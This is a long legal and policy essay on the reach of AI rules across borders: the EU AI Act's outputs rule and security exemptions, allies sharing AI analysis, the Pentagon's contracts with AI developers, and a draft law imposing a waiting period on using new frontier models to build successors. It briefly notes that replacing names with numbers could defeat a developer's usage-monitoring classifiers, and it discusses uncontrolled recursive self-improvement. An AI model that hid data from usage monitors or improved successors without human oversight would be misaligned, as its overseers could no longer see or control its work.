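Suppose a bank in Porto sends 10,000 loan applications to a contractor in Manila. The contractor runs them through a credit-scoring system built by a developer in Bangalore and returns a score for each applicant. Assessing people's creditworthiness is generally a high-risk use under the Act.

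The market test does not cover the developer, because it has supplied nothing in Europe. The bank is established in the Union, but it can argue that it is not a deployer because the contractor operates the system. But because the bank uses the scores in Porto, the outputs rule covers the contractor as deployer and the developer as provider, even though neither has an office in Europe. British interception law had no equivalent rule for messages that an ally had intercepted.

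The rule has a drawback for the regulator, because both companies that clearly owe duties are abroad, while the bank, which ordered the work and profits from it, can argue that it owes none. The EU also postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, shortly before most of them were due to apply, through an amending regulation discussed in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

### Where the outputs rule runs out

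The Manila contractor might have its analysts read each score and send Porto only a recommendation to lend or refuse. Yew and colleagues call this kind of addition a "human veneer" and suggest that a company could use one to argue that its product is not an AI system, because people do part of the work and the machine takes no action by itself. That argument looks weak because the Act's definition, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* page, requires only "varying levels of autonomy" and lists recommendations among a system's outputs. A machine that only advises can therefore still qualify.

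Placing analysts between the AI system and the bank works better against article 2(1)(c). The contractor can concede that it uses an AI system but argue that the bank received only an analyst's judgement and that the system's output never left Manila. A court should give this argument little weight if the analysts simply put the scores into words, but the argument is credible if they investigate each applicant and often disagree with the system.

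A regulator could look at how the analysts worked. If ten analysts cleared all 10,000 files in one eight-hour day, they spent less than 30 seconds on each, which is hardly enough time for an independent assessment. A low rate of disagreement with the system is weaker evidence of a superficial review, because careful analysts may agree with a good system. Yew and colleagues point out that people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice, so even an honest review may change little.

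The article applies when the output "is used" in the Union, while the recital refers to output "intended to be used" there. The difference matters when the output is resold. Suppose the contractor sells its scores to a data broker in Singapore, which sells them to the bank in Porto without telling anyone. The article's wording alone would cover the contractor, but the recital's would cover it only if someone could show that it intended the scores for use in the Union.

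Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles, so a regulator should expect to have to prove intent. The requirement is reasonable, since without it a small firm in Manila could come under European law because a customer forwarded an email. A contract that names the bank would prove intent, and 10,000 files full of Portuguese addresses probably would too. Using a broker makes intent much harder to prove. Article 2 has nothing like the broad definition of "knowledge" in the American export regulations, which would cover a contractor that deliberately avoided asking.

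For frontier AI, the most important limit on the outputs rule is that Article 2(1)(c) mentions only AI systems, while Article 2(1)(a) covers providers who place general-purpose models on the Union market. If the Bangalore developer built its credit scorer on a frontier model from a company that does not sell in Europe, the outputs rule would cover the scorer but apparently not the company that trained the model. That company's duties depend on whether the model is placed on the Union market, and sending scores to Porto does not obviously do that.

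Even when the rule applies, it can achieve little. Suppose a developer in California uses an unreleased model to write software for its Dublin office. If the model is part of an AI system, the software is an output used in the Union, and the developer may well be within the Act's scope. But writing software is not in itself a high-risk use, so the developer would have few duties for the system, and the heavy duties for frontier models apply only once a model is placed on the market. Under the Commission's broad view of internal use, this arrangement might count as placing the model on the market. If it does not, an EU regulator could have authority over the use of a model to score a single loan in Porto but not over how its foreign developer tests it.

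## AI work done by allied governments for one another

The exceptions to the outputs rule in the EU's AI Act are broadest when the foreign operator is a government or works for one. This is also where AI most closely resembles the intelligence precedent, because a state barred from using an AI system in a certain way could receive the result from an ally that is allowed to use it that way. No public case shows a government doing this to get around an AI rule, so reviewers have to use hypothetical cases to test the legal openings.

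### National security under the AI Act

Article 2(3) of the *EU AI Act* (2024) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also excludes foreign systems that have not been placed on the market or put into service in the EU, if their output is used there exclusively for those purposes. Both exclusions apply whatever type of body carries out the work.

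Suppose an American agency runs live face recognition on footage from a Brussels square and tells Belgium's civilian intelligence service who was there. If the service uses the names only to protect national security, the Act covers neither agency. The Act also would not stop the Belgian service from running the same system itself, so it gives intelligence services no reason to go to an ally. Any limits on the Belgian service come from other laws, mainly Belgium's, and a reviewer should check those for a gap like the one in RIPA.

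The EU AI Act excludes national security uses but covers law enforcement, where it bans some uses outright. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines on prohibited practices, the exclusion depends on the purpose of a use, not on who carries it out. The Act does not apply to a private company that identifies faces for an intelligence agency on a national security task, but it does apply to Europol and the EU border agency Frontex. Recital 24 brings a system built for national security within the Act once somebody uses it for police work, even temporarily.

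The Belgian service might pass the names it received from the American agency to the Antwerp police for a burglary inquiry. The output would then no longer be used in the Union exclusively for national security, and the American agency would lose that exclusion. A Belgian regulator could do little about a foreign intelligence agency, though. It could question the Antwerp police, who would argue that they had used a list of names and not an AI system.

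The line between national security and policing is also hard to draw. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that EU law defines national security and public security in similar terms, and that terrorism can fall under both. The EU's Court of Justice distinguishes them partly by timing. A threat to national security is serious and present or foreseeable, whereas public security involves a general and permanent risk of disturbances or crime. A supplier can hardly apply that test when it puts a product on the market.

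These exclusions mention AI systems but not general-purpose models. A frontier developer that sells a model in Europe therefore seems to keep its duties as the model's provider even if some of its customers are defence ministries. It is less clear whether a developer that supplies a model only to defence ministries has these duties.

### Police cooperation and adequate safeguards

Article 2(4) of the EU AI Act exempts foreign public authorities that use AI systems as part of police or judicial cooperation with the EU or a member state. The exemption applies only if the foreign country provides adequate safeguards for people's rights and freedoms. International organisations can qualify on the same terms. According to recital 22, private bodies can also qualify if a foreign state has entrusted them with tasks that support this cooperation.

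The Act bans using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. In a hypothetical case, the Antwerp police send the names of 5,000 residents to a police force outside the EU, whose software makes such predictions and returns 40 names. The foreign force is exempt if its country's safeguards are adequate.

Whether the Antwerp police have broken the ban depends largely on whether they count as a deployer of the software. Under the Commission's guidelines, an organisation remains the deployer when outsiders operate a system on its behalf and "under its responsibility and control". That description fits a hired contractor well but a foreign police force badly, because nobody in Antwerp controls how that force runs its software.

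Under Recital 22, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, European authorities that use such outputs "remain accountable to ensure their use complies with Union law". But the ban applies to using a system, and the recital does not identify any rule against acting on another force's prediction. A court could rely on the recital's stated aim of preventing circumvention, though a recital cannot create a prohibition by itself. Data protection law gives a regulator a stronger basis to intervene, because the police would have to justify sending 5,000 people's details abroad.

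The national market surveillance authorities that supervise AI in policing and justice judge whether the safeguards are adequate. These are normally data protection authorities or bodies with similar independence. They are a sensible choice, but Article 2(4) does not require an assessment before the first exchange or provide for a common list of approved countries, so the Spanish authority could accept a country that the Dutch one rejects.

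The texts also differ on what the authority should assess. Under the article, it assesses whether the foreign country provides adequate safeguards, but under the recital and the guidelines, it assesses whether the cooperation agreement includes them. A country could sign an agreement with adequate safeguards and still have weak domestic law. The authority has no power to inspect the foreign force's software, so it may have little evidence besides the agreement. The recital says only that governments should make "utmost efforts" to bring these agreements into line with the Act when renegotiating them.

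### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI and human rights in May 2024. Four of the Five Eyes governments could take part in the negotiations, Britain as a member and the United States, Canada and Australia as observers.

The convention's exclusion for national security is looser than the AI Act's. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) says a party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", whoever carries them out. The convention does not apply to matters of national defence. It covers ordinary police work unless national security interests are at stake.

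The convention covers companies that act for a public authority, including contractors. The explanatory report describes delegation only to private actors, which leaves open who is responsible when an authority delegates the work to another government.

Excluded activities must still comply with international human rights law. Under the explanatory report, any interference with rights should have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. Britain's obligations include the European Convention on Human Rights and the safeguards for foreign intercepts in *Big Brother Watch*. The United States, Canada and Australia are not parties to the European Convention, so the explanatory report's standard is less demanding for them.

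The AI convention adds little on national security inside the EU either. According to an EU text on EU Monitor, the Union will implement the convention mainly through the AI Act, which has its own national security exclusion.

### Four ways to use an ally's AI

Allies cooperate openly on AI, mostly against shared threats. In June 2026, officials from the Five Eyes countries jointly warned that frontier models would make hackers much more capable, according to Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Five Eyes Nations Discuss AI To Combat Terrorism, Organised Crime* (2026) reports that their security ministers discussed AI, terrorism and organised crime in Sydney that August. In October, Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier risks and to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according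 to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). These are ordinary forms of cooperation, and no public evidence suggests that any of them let a government avoid its own law.

AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, has gone further in sharing the technology itself. In a 2023 trial in England, the three countries exchanged AI models and retrained them while drones were in the air. They later announced common algorithms for processing data from each other's sonar buoys. Allies could pool phone records in much the same way, which would raise questions about domestic surveillance that hunting submarines does not.

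Intelligence law mostly regulates how agencies obtain communications, which happens before any AI analysis. Fortune (2026) describes experts' warnings that AI can combine scattered data, such as a person's location, finances and search history, into a full picture of their life. Each record may be harmless on its own, and an agency may hold all of them lawfully. To see how far existing law would help, suppose country A bans its agencies from using AI to profile its residents in bulk, and its ally B has no such ban.

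**Requesting an analysis.** Country A's agency could send country B two million location records and ask which of the people in them attend protests. A rule like section 9 of Britain's surveillance statute would not apply, because nobody intercepts anything. The American ban on requests is broader. It covers any activity that Executive Order 12333 forbids, but it does not cover an analysis that only another law or a contract forbids. Rules on sending data abroad, like those the courts demanded of Sweden and Germany, are more useful, but they help much less if B already has its own data on A's residents and A sends only a question.

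B might send A, unasked, a daily list of A's residents whom B's model flags as likely extremists. Neither section 9 nor the American ban applies, just as neither applies to intercepts that an ally sends unasked. Even a requested list could fall outside the European court's safeguards for foreign intercepts if B's model used only commercial data. A might also not know that a model produced the list, in which case A's overseers would have no reason to ask about the model's error rate.

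Allied analysts who query each other's AI models would have a precedent in shared database access. Just Security's *The "Backdoor Search Loophole" Isn't Our Only Problem* cites press reports that Five Eyes partners could reach NSA databases of collected data, such as XKEYSCORE. Under an amending Act that Parliament passed in 2024, British intelligence services need a warrant to examine certain bulk personal datasets that somebody else holds. This requirement might cover an ally's database, but it is doubtful that it covers a model trained on the database, because the model consists of weights and contains no list of records to examine.

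Querying would be the legally riskiest of the four for police in the EU. An officer in Antwerp who chooses the questions and decides how to use the answers has much more control over the system than one who receives a finished list. The officer's force would probably be a deployer located in the Union, and Article 2(4) exempts only the foreign authority.

**Running a shared system.** Five agencies could train one model on pooled intercepts and each keep a copy. An agency can withhold a report about its own citizens from a partner, but it cannot easily remove what a model has learned from those citizens' messages. Legislators wrote the existing safeguards for records that an inspector can list, trace and order an agency to delete. National law would still govern what each agency contributed and how its staff used the model's answers. The training data would be harder to inspect, since the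 third-party rule could prevent each country's overseer from seeing what the partners contributed.

### Company terms on government surveillance

A developer can set its own limits by contract. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic drop terms that barred using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* reports that he threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, which could stop other government contractors from using its products. *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI in those ways. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the technology for "any lawful purpose". Tech Policy Press infers that the government considers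 some mass domestic surveillance lawful.

Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon made the designation. A federal judge called it retaliation, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. The litigation continues. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the company asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to revisit a 2–1 ruling on the designation.

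OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline for Anthropic. The agreement allows use for "all lawful purposes", and after criticism the two sides added a clause on surveillance. The clause, which The Decoder reproduces, bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including tracking them through data bought from companies. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the system. The Intercept (2026) found the company's statements that week muddled, and OpenAI has not released enough of the agreement for outsiders to check that the NSA is excluded.

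Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* cites an unnamed source who said the terms effectively allow whatever is technically legal. That was a fair objection to the original terms, but the added clause goes somewhat further because it covers purchased data. American agencies have often been able to buy data that they would need a warrant to collect. The word "intentionally" could still exempt Americans' data that the Pentagon picks up while looking for something else.

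The clause protects Americans but offers little protection to people in allied countries, so a Pentagon analyst could use the model to profile residents of Leeds at Britain's request without breaching it. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* suggests that US rules on mass surveillance generally treat people from the other Five Eyes countries much like Americans. But that protection rests largely on understandings between the agencies, and section 702 still allows the NSA to target a British person abroad.

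The clause also does not bind an allied government that has its own contract. If a British ministry used an OpenAI model to profile Americans and sent the Pentagon the results, the Pentagon could say that it had not used the system. Whether the profiling was allowed would depend on the terms of the ministry's contract. The clause would probably apply if a British liaison officer did the profiling on the Pentagon's system, because it restricts what the system may do and is not limited to American staff.

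OpenAI also uses technical controls, supplying the model to the Pentagon only through the cloud and running classifiers, which are programs that check how people use it. This lets the company see the work wherever the user is, which few intelligence overseers can do. But to detect surveillance of Americans, a classifier has to identify whose data is being used, and that may be impossible if an ally has replaced the names with numbers.

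### The dispute over the exemptions

Governments have good reasons to want these exemptions. If an ally's system identifies a likely bomber, police cannot wait for a regulator to assess the software. A technical description of the system might reveal how the ally collects its intelligence. Allies may also share less with a country that imposes conditions on them, as Germany's foreign intelligence service reportedly feared at Bad Aibling. Recital 24 also gives a constitutional reason, which is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

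Critics reply that these are reasons for special rules, not for excluding the subject from the law. During the negotiations on the Council of Europe's convention, ECNL (2023), a European centre for non-profit law, argued that human rights treaties already let states restrict rights for national security if they show that the restriction has a clear legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. Exempting the whole field of national security means that states don't have to show this under the new convention. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) likewise calls the exclusion a "blanket exemption".

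Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's exclusion also conflicts with EU case law. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that the national security exception covers only purely governmental activity, and that EU law still applies when a state imposes duties on private companies. The Act excludes both kinds of activity. The court could narrow the exclusion by applying its earlier reasoning. In the meantime, data protection law still covers personal data that came from companies or the police.

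Vogiatzoglou also doubts that many suppliers will profit from building systems solely for national security. This doubt looks less reassuring after 2026, since Anthropic's Pentagon contract alone was worth $200 million.

Urgency is the weakest of the governments' arguments for a permanent exemption. The AI Act already lets police start using live face recognition in an emergency without prior authorisation, if they apply for it within 24 hours. Secrecy justifies keeping a system's details from the public more than it justifies keeping them from an inspector with a security clearance. The governments' fear that allies would share less with them is harder to answer, because no court can order an ally to share. Germany has restricted its foreign intelligence service's cooperation with partners since 2022. Comparing what those partners sent before and after would test that fear, but only the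 governments have the figures.

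## Writing a rule that reaches partners abroad

A country's parliament can decide what its own companies may request, pay for, supply and accept, even though it cannot make a foreign laboratory obey its laws. Those choices matter most for rules on research, because a research project can move abroad much faster than a data centre. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a rule in November 2026.

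### A waiting period for new models

AI models already help developers build the next ones. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with this help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor and no human intervenes or understands how. His proposal, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), would bar anyone from using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

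Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants developers to stop altogether.

Even the longer wait would slow AI development by only a few months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Lifland, who writes for the same project, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they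 suggest that a leading developer could avoid much of the delay by using a single foreign partner to get around the wait.

### The one-sentence ban

A parliament might begin with this:

> No developer may use a new frontier model in A to improve a later frontier model until 60 days after it finishes training the new one.

The law needs to define "new". If it means at least ten points better on an agreed index than the developer's previous model, a developer can make three upgrades of six points each, 18 points in total, without ever having to wait. If the law instead measures from the last model that completed a wait, the second upgrade brings the total to 12 points and triggers a wait.

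The starting date is also open to dispute, because the developer decides when training has finished. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the clock only when the developer releases the model to the public. Patel argues that using a model to build its successor is riskier than releasing it, so a developer that is not confident enough to release a model should not use it for that research. A release date is also easy to check from abroad. But unless the law specified a general release in country A, a developer could start the clock with a tiny launch in country B. Foreign rivals could also use the released model for their own research while its maker waited. Starting the clock when A's agency receives notice that training is complete gives a firm date without requiring a release.

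### A foreign subsidiary

The developer finishes a model on 1 March, notifies the agency and sends the weights to its wholly owned subsidiary in B the next day. Engineers there use the model to find faster training methods and send the code back in early April, weeks before the waiting period ends on 30 April. The ban does not apply because the use took place outside A and a separate legal person was responsible for it.

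Adding "anywhere in the world" deals with the location. The words need to be in the statute because American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise.

An ownership test extends the rule to entities that are legally separate from the developer but controlled by it. It could define a controlled entity as "any entity in which the developer holds more than half the shares or votes, or whose decisions it can direct in practice". The American chip rule of November 2026 traces ownership from a data centre's customer up to its ultimate parent, whereas a pacing rule has to trace it from the developer at home down to its subsidiaries. Officials have to do some work on company records to apply the test, and it fails when no single owner has control.

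A headquarters test could bind "any developer with its head office in A". This test is simple to apply, but a company could avoid it by moving its head office and keeping its laboratories in A. The definition should therefore also include developers that are incorporated in A or develop models there.

The parent should pay the penalty for its subsidiary's conduct. American sanctions on Iran have worked this way since 2012. They forbid foreign companies that Americans own or control to deal with Iran, and the American parent is liable for civil penalties. The developer's ban now reads:

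> A developer may not use a new frontier model to improve a later frontier model until 60 days after the agency receives notice that the new model is complete. This ban applies anywhere in the world, whether the developer acts itself or through an entity it controls.

### A joint venture, and two treaties on helping others

Next, the developer gives its weights to a joint venture in B. The developer owns 40% of the venture, and two local companies own 30% each. The venture uses the model for research and shares the results with all three owners. The second draft does not cover the venture if no owner can direct it alone.

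If Parliament lowered the ownership threshold to 25%, the developer would be answerable for decisions on which the other owners can outvote it, and five partners with 20% each would still escape the rule. A better solution is to regulate what the developer contributed, in this case the model. Two arms control treaties take this approach.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as well as underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the territory of the state responsible. The first paragraph of article I requires each party to prohibit, prevent and refrain from such explosions "at any place under its jurisdiction or control". That paragraph alone would have let a party help conduct such a test in another country. The second paragraph therefore requires parties to refrain from "causing, encouraging,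 or in any way participating in" such explosions "anywhere".

The second paragraph applies even if the country conducting the test has not joined the treaty. France and China stayed out and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Parties could not take part in those tests, but article I did not stop them from collecting the debris and learning from it. The second paragraph also bans participation only in the kinds of explosion that the treaty prohibits, so Britain could test underground in Nevada with American help until 1991, as long as the debris stayed within the United States.

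Article I of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the states it recognises as nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. They also may not "in any way" assist, encourage or induce a state without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them. This second ban covers only help to states without nuclear weapons, so the article does not prevent the United States from helping Britain design a warhead.

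The word "control" has caused a long dispute. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in several European countries whose pilots train to drop them in a war. American governments have argued that this is not a transfer, because American forces keep control of the bombs in peacetime. Critics say the arrangement breaches at least the treaty's purpose. An AI developer could make a similar argument if it let a partner use a model over a network but kept the weights, so a ban on transfers should mention access as well as weights.

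The treaties' wording needs adapting before a court can apply it to companies. "Encouraging" could include a chief executive's speech praising a foreign laboratory's research, and judges would be reluctant to punish that. "Help or induce" is narrower and easier to prove. The clause must also cover help with work that is lawful where it takes place. If it only banned helping someone to break the law, the joint venture would escape, because B's law permits its research. The third draft therefore adds:

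> No developer may knowingly help or induce anyone to do what the developer may not do itself, including by supplying weights, access to a model, computing power, money or staff.

This covers the joint venture regardless of how much of it the developer owns. The burden falls mostly on ordinary business. Suppose the developer releases its model to paying customers on 10 March. It should not be liable whenever one of thousands of customers turns out to be doing frontier research, and the word "knowingly" prevents that. But if it learns that one customer is a frontier laboratory in B, it has to refuse that customer's research use until the wait ends.

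If a rule depends on what a developer knows, the developer could choose not to ask who its customers are. Borrowing the broad definition of knowledge in the American export regulations would prevent it from using ignorance as an excuse, though developers would have to pay for more checks. The definition would still not cover a developer whose partner lies convincingly, and it shouldn't, because that developer would have done what the law required.

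### A contractor

Now suppose the developer hires a research company in B and supplies no model. The contractor has access to a new frontier model from a laboratory in B, where no law requires a wait. The developer offers $20 million for a training method that would cut the cost of its next run by a third, and has no particular reason to suspect how the contractor will find it. The developer does not control the contractor and can argue that it did not knowingly help anyone do anything forbidden.

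An attribution clause avoids the argument about knowledge:

> Work that anyone does on a developer's order, or with money that the developer provided for that work, counts as the developer's own.

The clause makes the developer responsible for choosing a contractor that waits. The phrase "for that work" exempts general donations. Without it, a developer that gave a university in B an unrestricted grant might be responsible for every experiment there. The main drawback is that developers become liable for methods they cannot observe, so some will stop hiring small foreign firms that cannot document their research. The clause fails if the contractor develops the method at its own expense and looks for a buyer afterwards.

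Parliament could also forbid the request itself, as American and British surveillance law does: "No developer may ask anyone to do what the developer may not do itself." A developer would breach this rule by emailing the request, even if the contractor refused. The agency could prove the breach with documents in A, without having to establish what happened in a foreign laboratory. The ban would be a small burden on honest companies, though their lawyers would have to word enquiries to foreign laboratories carefully. It would not cover unsolicited offers. A developer might also say that it had asked only for results, which is how British judges described the request for the EncroChat messages. The definition of a request should therefore include asking for the product of the forbidden work.

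Written assurances make these duties more manageable. Since 2024 the EU has required exporters of certain sensitive goods to ban re-export to Russia in many of their contracts. A pacing law could similarly require that "the contractor states which models it will use, agrees to observe the waiting period and binds its subcontractors to the same terms". The developer could then sue a contractor for breach of contract if it broke its promise, and the agency would have a named person to question. But some good contractors would refuse to reveal their methods, and a signature adds little if the contractor is dishonest or B's courts will not enforce the promise. A developer should therefore have to show that it made reasonable checks, as well as produce a signed form, to escape liability.

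### An unsolicited gift of weights

On 10 March, a laboratory in B sends the developer the weights of a model better than anything in A. The developer did not order the model, pay for it or help to build it. The transfer could be as ordinary as a public download. The third draft counts time from a notice that training is complete, but nobody in A trained this model, so it is unclear who should give notice.

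A clause on equal conditions applies the same wait to received models:

> A developer that obtains a new frontier model from anyone else must give notice and wait as if it had trained the model itself.

The developer can study the gift immediately but cannot use it to improve its next model until 60 days after giving notice. This also closes the gap that the test ban left for debris, because the rule applies to using the result, no matter who did the work.

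The clause removes only part of the advantage of being given a model by a laboratory that never waits. If the laboratory built three generations in a row, using each to improve the next immediately, it would have skipped three waits totaling 180 days under A's law. A recipient that waits only 60 days is still 120 days ahead of where lawful development would have put it. Parliament could require 60 days for each wait the supplier skipped, but the recipient of a public download would rarely know the model's history. It seems more workable to start with 60 days and let the agency extend the wait when it has evidence that the supplier skipped waits, which would fit the discretion Amodei wants the agency to have.

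The laboratory might instead send a training method or some code. Equal conditions are much harder to justify for ideas. A parliament could not sensibly forbid engineers from reading a published paper because someone had used a new model to write it. The attribution clause covers unpublished results that the developer ordered, and the law should probably not cover other ideas. A partner could exploit that gap, but closing it would seriously damage ordinary science.

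The clause's main drawback is that it puts developers in A at a competitive disadvantage. They have to wait two months to use a published model for research, while a company in B can use it on the first day. That is tolerable if the model is only slightly better than what A already has. If foreign models are consistently far ahead, developers in A will demand an exemption, and they may well get it.

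### Effects and purpose

An effects test would apply A's law directly to foreign companies. Its wording could be adapted from a 1982 American antitrust statute to cover "conduct abroad that has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect in A". The test would then apply to such conduct by a laboratory in B, even if the laboratory had no connection to any of A's companies.

A pacing law is better off without this test. It works in antitrust because a price-fixing agreement has identifiable victims in a particular market, but the effects of faster AI development aren't confined in that way. If a dangerous model in B can harm everyone, almost all frontier research has foreseeable effects in A, and the test no longer limits the law to cases with a real connection to A. Using it would also strain A's relations with other governments, which could claim the same power over A's developers.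 And it would achieve little against a company with no staff, assets or customers in A.

A purpose test is more useful as a reserve power. It could provide that "if a main purpose of an arrangement is to avoid the waiting period, the agency may order the developer to observe it". Britain has had a general rule against abusive tax arrangements since 2013, because legislators cannot list every scheme in advance. A purpose test covers arrangements that nobody thought of, but it makes the law less predictable for companies with several motives, such as a developer that opens a laboratory in B for its engineers but also welcomes the absence of a wait. The test would fail if the agency could not obtain evidence of the motive, a weakness it shares with Britain's old policy on "deliberate circumvention". If the agency could only order the developer to wait, and not fine it, a mistaken finding would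 do little harm.

### The limits of extraterritorial law

International law treats making a rule about conduct abroad differently from enforcing it there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but it gave states much more freedom to apply their laws to events abroad. Today governments generally expect a state to have a real connection to the conduct it regulates, such as the nationality of the person responsible or effects on the state's territory.

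The pacing law has a strong legal basis because it places every duty on a developer with a base in A. The developer sends weights from A, or signs contracts or receives a gift there. Holding the developer responsible for a foreign subsidiary is also fairly secure, since the law regulates how the parent uses its control. Fining the subsidiary itself would be more doubtful, because a company normally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated.

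In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. A court in The Hague ordered one of them, Sensor Nederland, to deliver its equipment anyway. The judge treated the subsidiary as a Dutch company and found that American control did not justify applying the embargo to it. The British and French governments also pressed companies to honour their contracts, and the United States lifted the restrictions that November.

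Trade law may limit the clause on equal conditions. The United States once barred imports of shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles in the way it required. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body objected to how the United States had applied the ban, partly because it had in effect required other countries to copy the American programme. In 2001 the appeal body accepted a revised version that allowed foreign programmes of comparable effectiveness. How trade agreements treat downloaded weights is unsettled, but a pacing law would be easier to defend if it recognised comparable foreign waiting periods.

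Recognition also prevents a model from having to wait twice. Suppose B adopts a 60-day wait, and a laboratory there sends its model to a partner in A on the last day. If A then starts another 60-day wait, the model waits 120 days, although neither parliament intended more than 60. *AI regulation* describes the underlying trade-off as one between regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation. It predicts pressure for clubs of countries with similar interests to harmonise their rules, but also that their differences will make this harder. A waiting period is a promising rule for such a club to harmonise, because members need to agree on little more than the number of days and what counts as a new model.

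No clause can slow a laboratory in B that works alone. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei also wants coordination with China, alongside continued export controls, but he opposes a pause and expects more from domestic measures. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make powerful AI safe. If Lifland is right, even a domestic law with no loopholes would not be enough.

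### Conflicts with the partner's law

A subsidiary may also face conflicting orders from A and B. Since 1996, an EU regulation has barred European companies from complying with certain American sanctions laws, and China adopted similar blocking rules in 2021. B could likewise bar companies on its territory from following A's waiting period, or order the developer's subsidiary to use the new model for a national research programme.

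Punishing the parent for something that B's law compels would be unfair, but a broad defence would invite abuse, because a friendly government might issue an order at the company's request. The defence should require a binding order that the developer did not seek, prompt notice to A's agency and reasonable efforts to resist the order. The developer should also not be allowed to use the results until the wait ends. This last condition removes most of the reason to arrange an order, and the agency can check compliance at the developer's laboratories in A.

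### Exceptions for safety work

Outside testing is most useful soon after a developer finishes a model, which is when the wait applies. A foreign institute's report on a model's weaknesses may help the developer improve its next model, so a cautious lawyer could advise against sending the model at all. The law would then deter cooperation that makes frontier AI safer.

Parekh reports that Anthropic's voluntary wait permits safety and security work. The commitment, which Häggström quotes, covers only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". That wording suits a company's experiment but would leave a large gap in a statute. Engineers could start a project to make a model more reliable, find a much cheaper way to train it, and truthfully say that they had been aiming for safety.

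An exception is narrower if it depends on how people use the results. Suppose the developer sends its model to a government institute in B on 3 March to test whether it could help someone make a nerve agent. The institute's chemists find that the model's instructions fail because of a reasoning error. The developer may use the report immediately to strengthen the current model's safeguards, but must wait until 30 April to use it to improve the next model's reasoning. Some useful work would have to wait eight weeks, which is a modest delay.

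The law should also name the permitted activities, such as testing for dangerous abilities, fixing safeguards and protecting weights. The agency could approve established evaluators in advance so that urgent tests don't have to wait for a licence. Each approval should expire unless the agency renews it, because an evaluator may later start building models or be bought by a company that does.

### The final text

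With the remaining clauses and exceptions, the one-sentence ban becomes:

> 1. A developer may not use a new frontier model, whoever trained it, to improve a later frontier model until 60 days after the agency receives the developer's notice that it has completed or obtained the new model. The agency may extend this period.
>
> 2. A model is new if it is significantly more capable than the last model that completed a waiting period.
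>
> 3. This law applies to conduct anywhere in the world by a frontier developer that is incorporated in A, has its head office there or develops models there.
>
> 4. A developer is responsible for the conduct of any entity it controls, and for work that anyone does on its order or with money it provided for that work.
>
> 5. A developer may not ask anyone to do what subsection 1 forbids the developer to do, or ask for the results. It may not knowingly help or induce anyone to do it, including by supplying weights, access to a model, computing power, money or staff. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the facts.
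>
> 6. Before sharing a new frontier model or commissioning frontier research, a developer must get the recipient's or contractor's written agreement to observe the waiting period and must make reasonable checks. A developer that has done both is not liable for a breach that the other party concealed.
>
> 7. A developer may share or use a new frontier model for listed safety and security work with agency-approved evaluators. It may not use the results to improve a later frontier model before the waiting period ends.
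>
> 8. The agency may count time that a model has waited under a comparable foreign law. A developer is not liable for conduct that foreign law compels if it did not seek the order, notified the agency promptly, made reasonable efforts to resist and does not use the results before the waiting period ends.
>
> 9. If a main purpose of an arrangement is to avoid the waiting period, the agency may order the developer to observe it.

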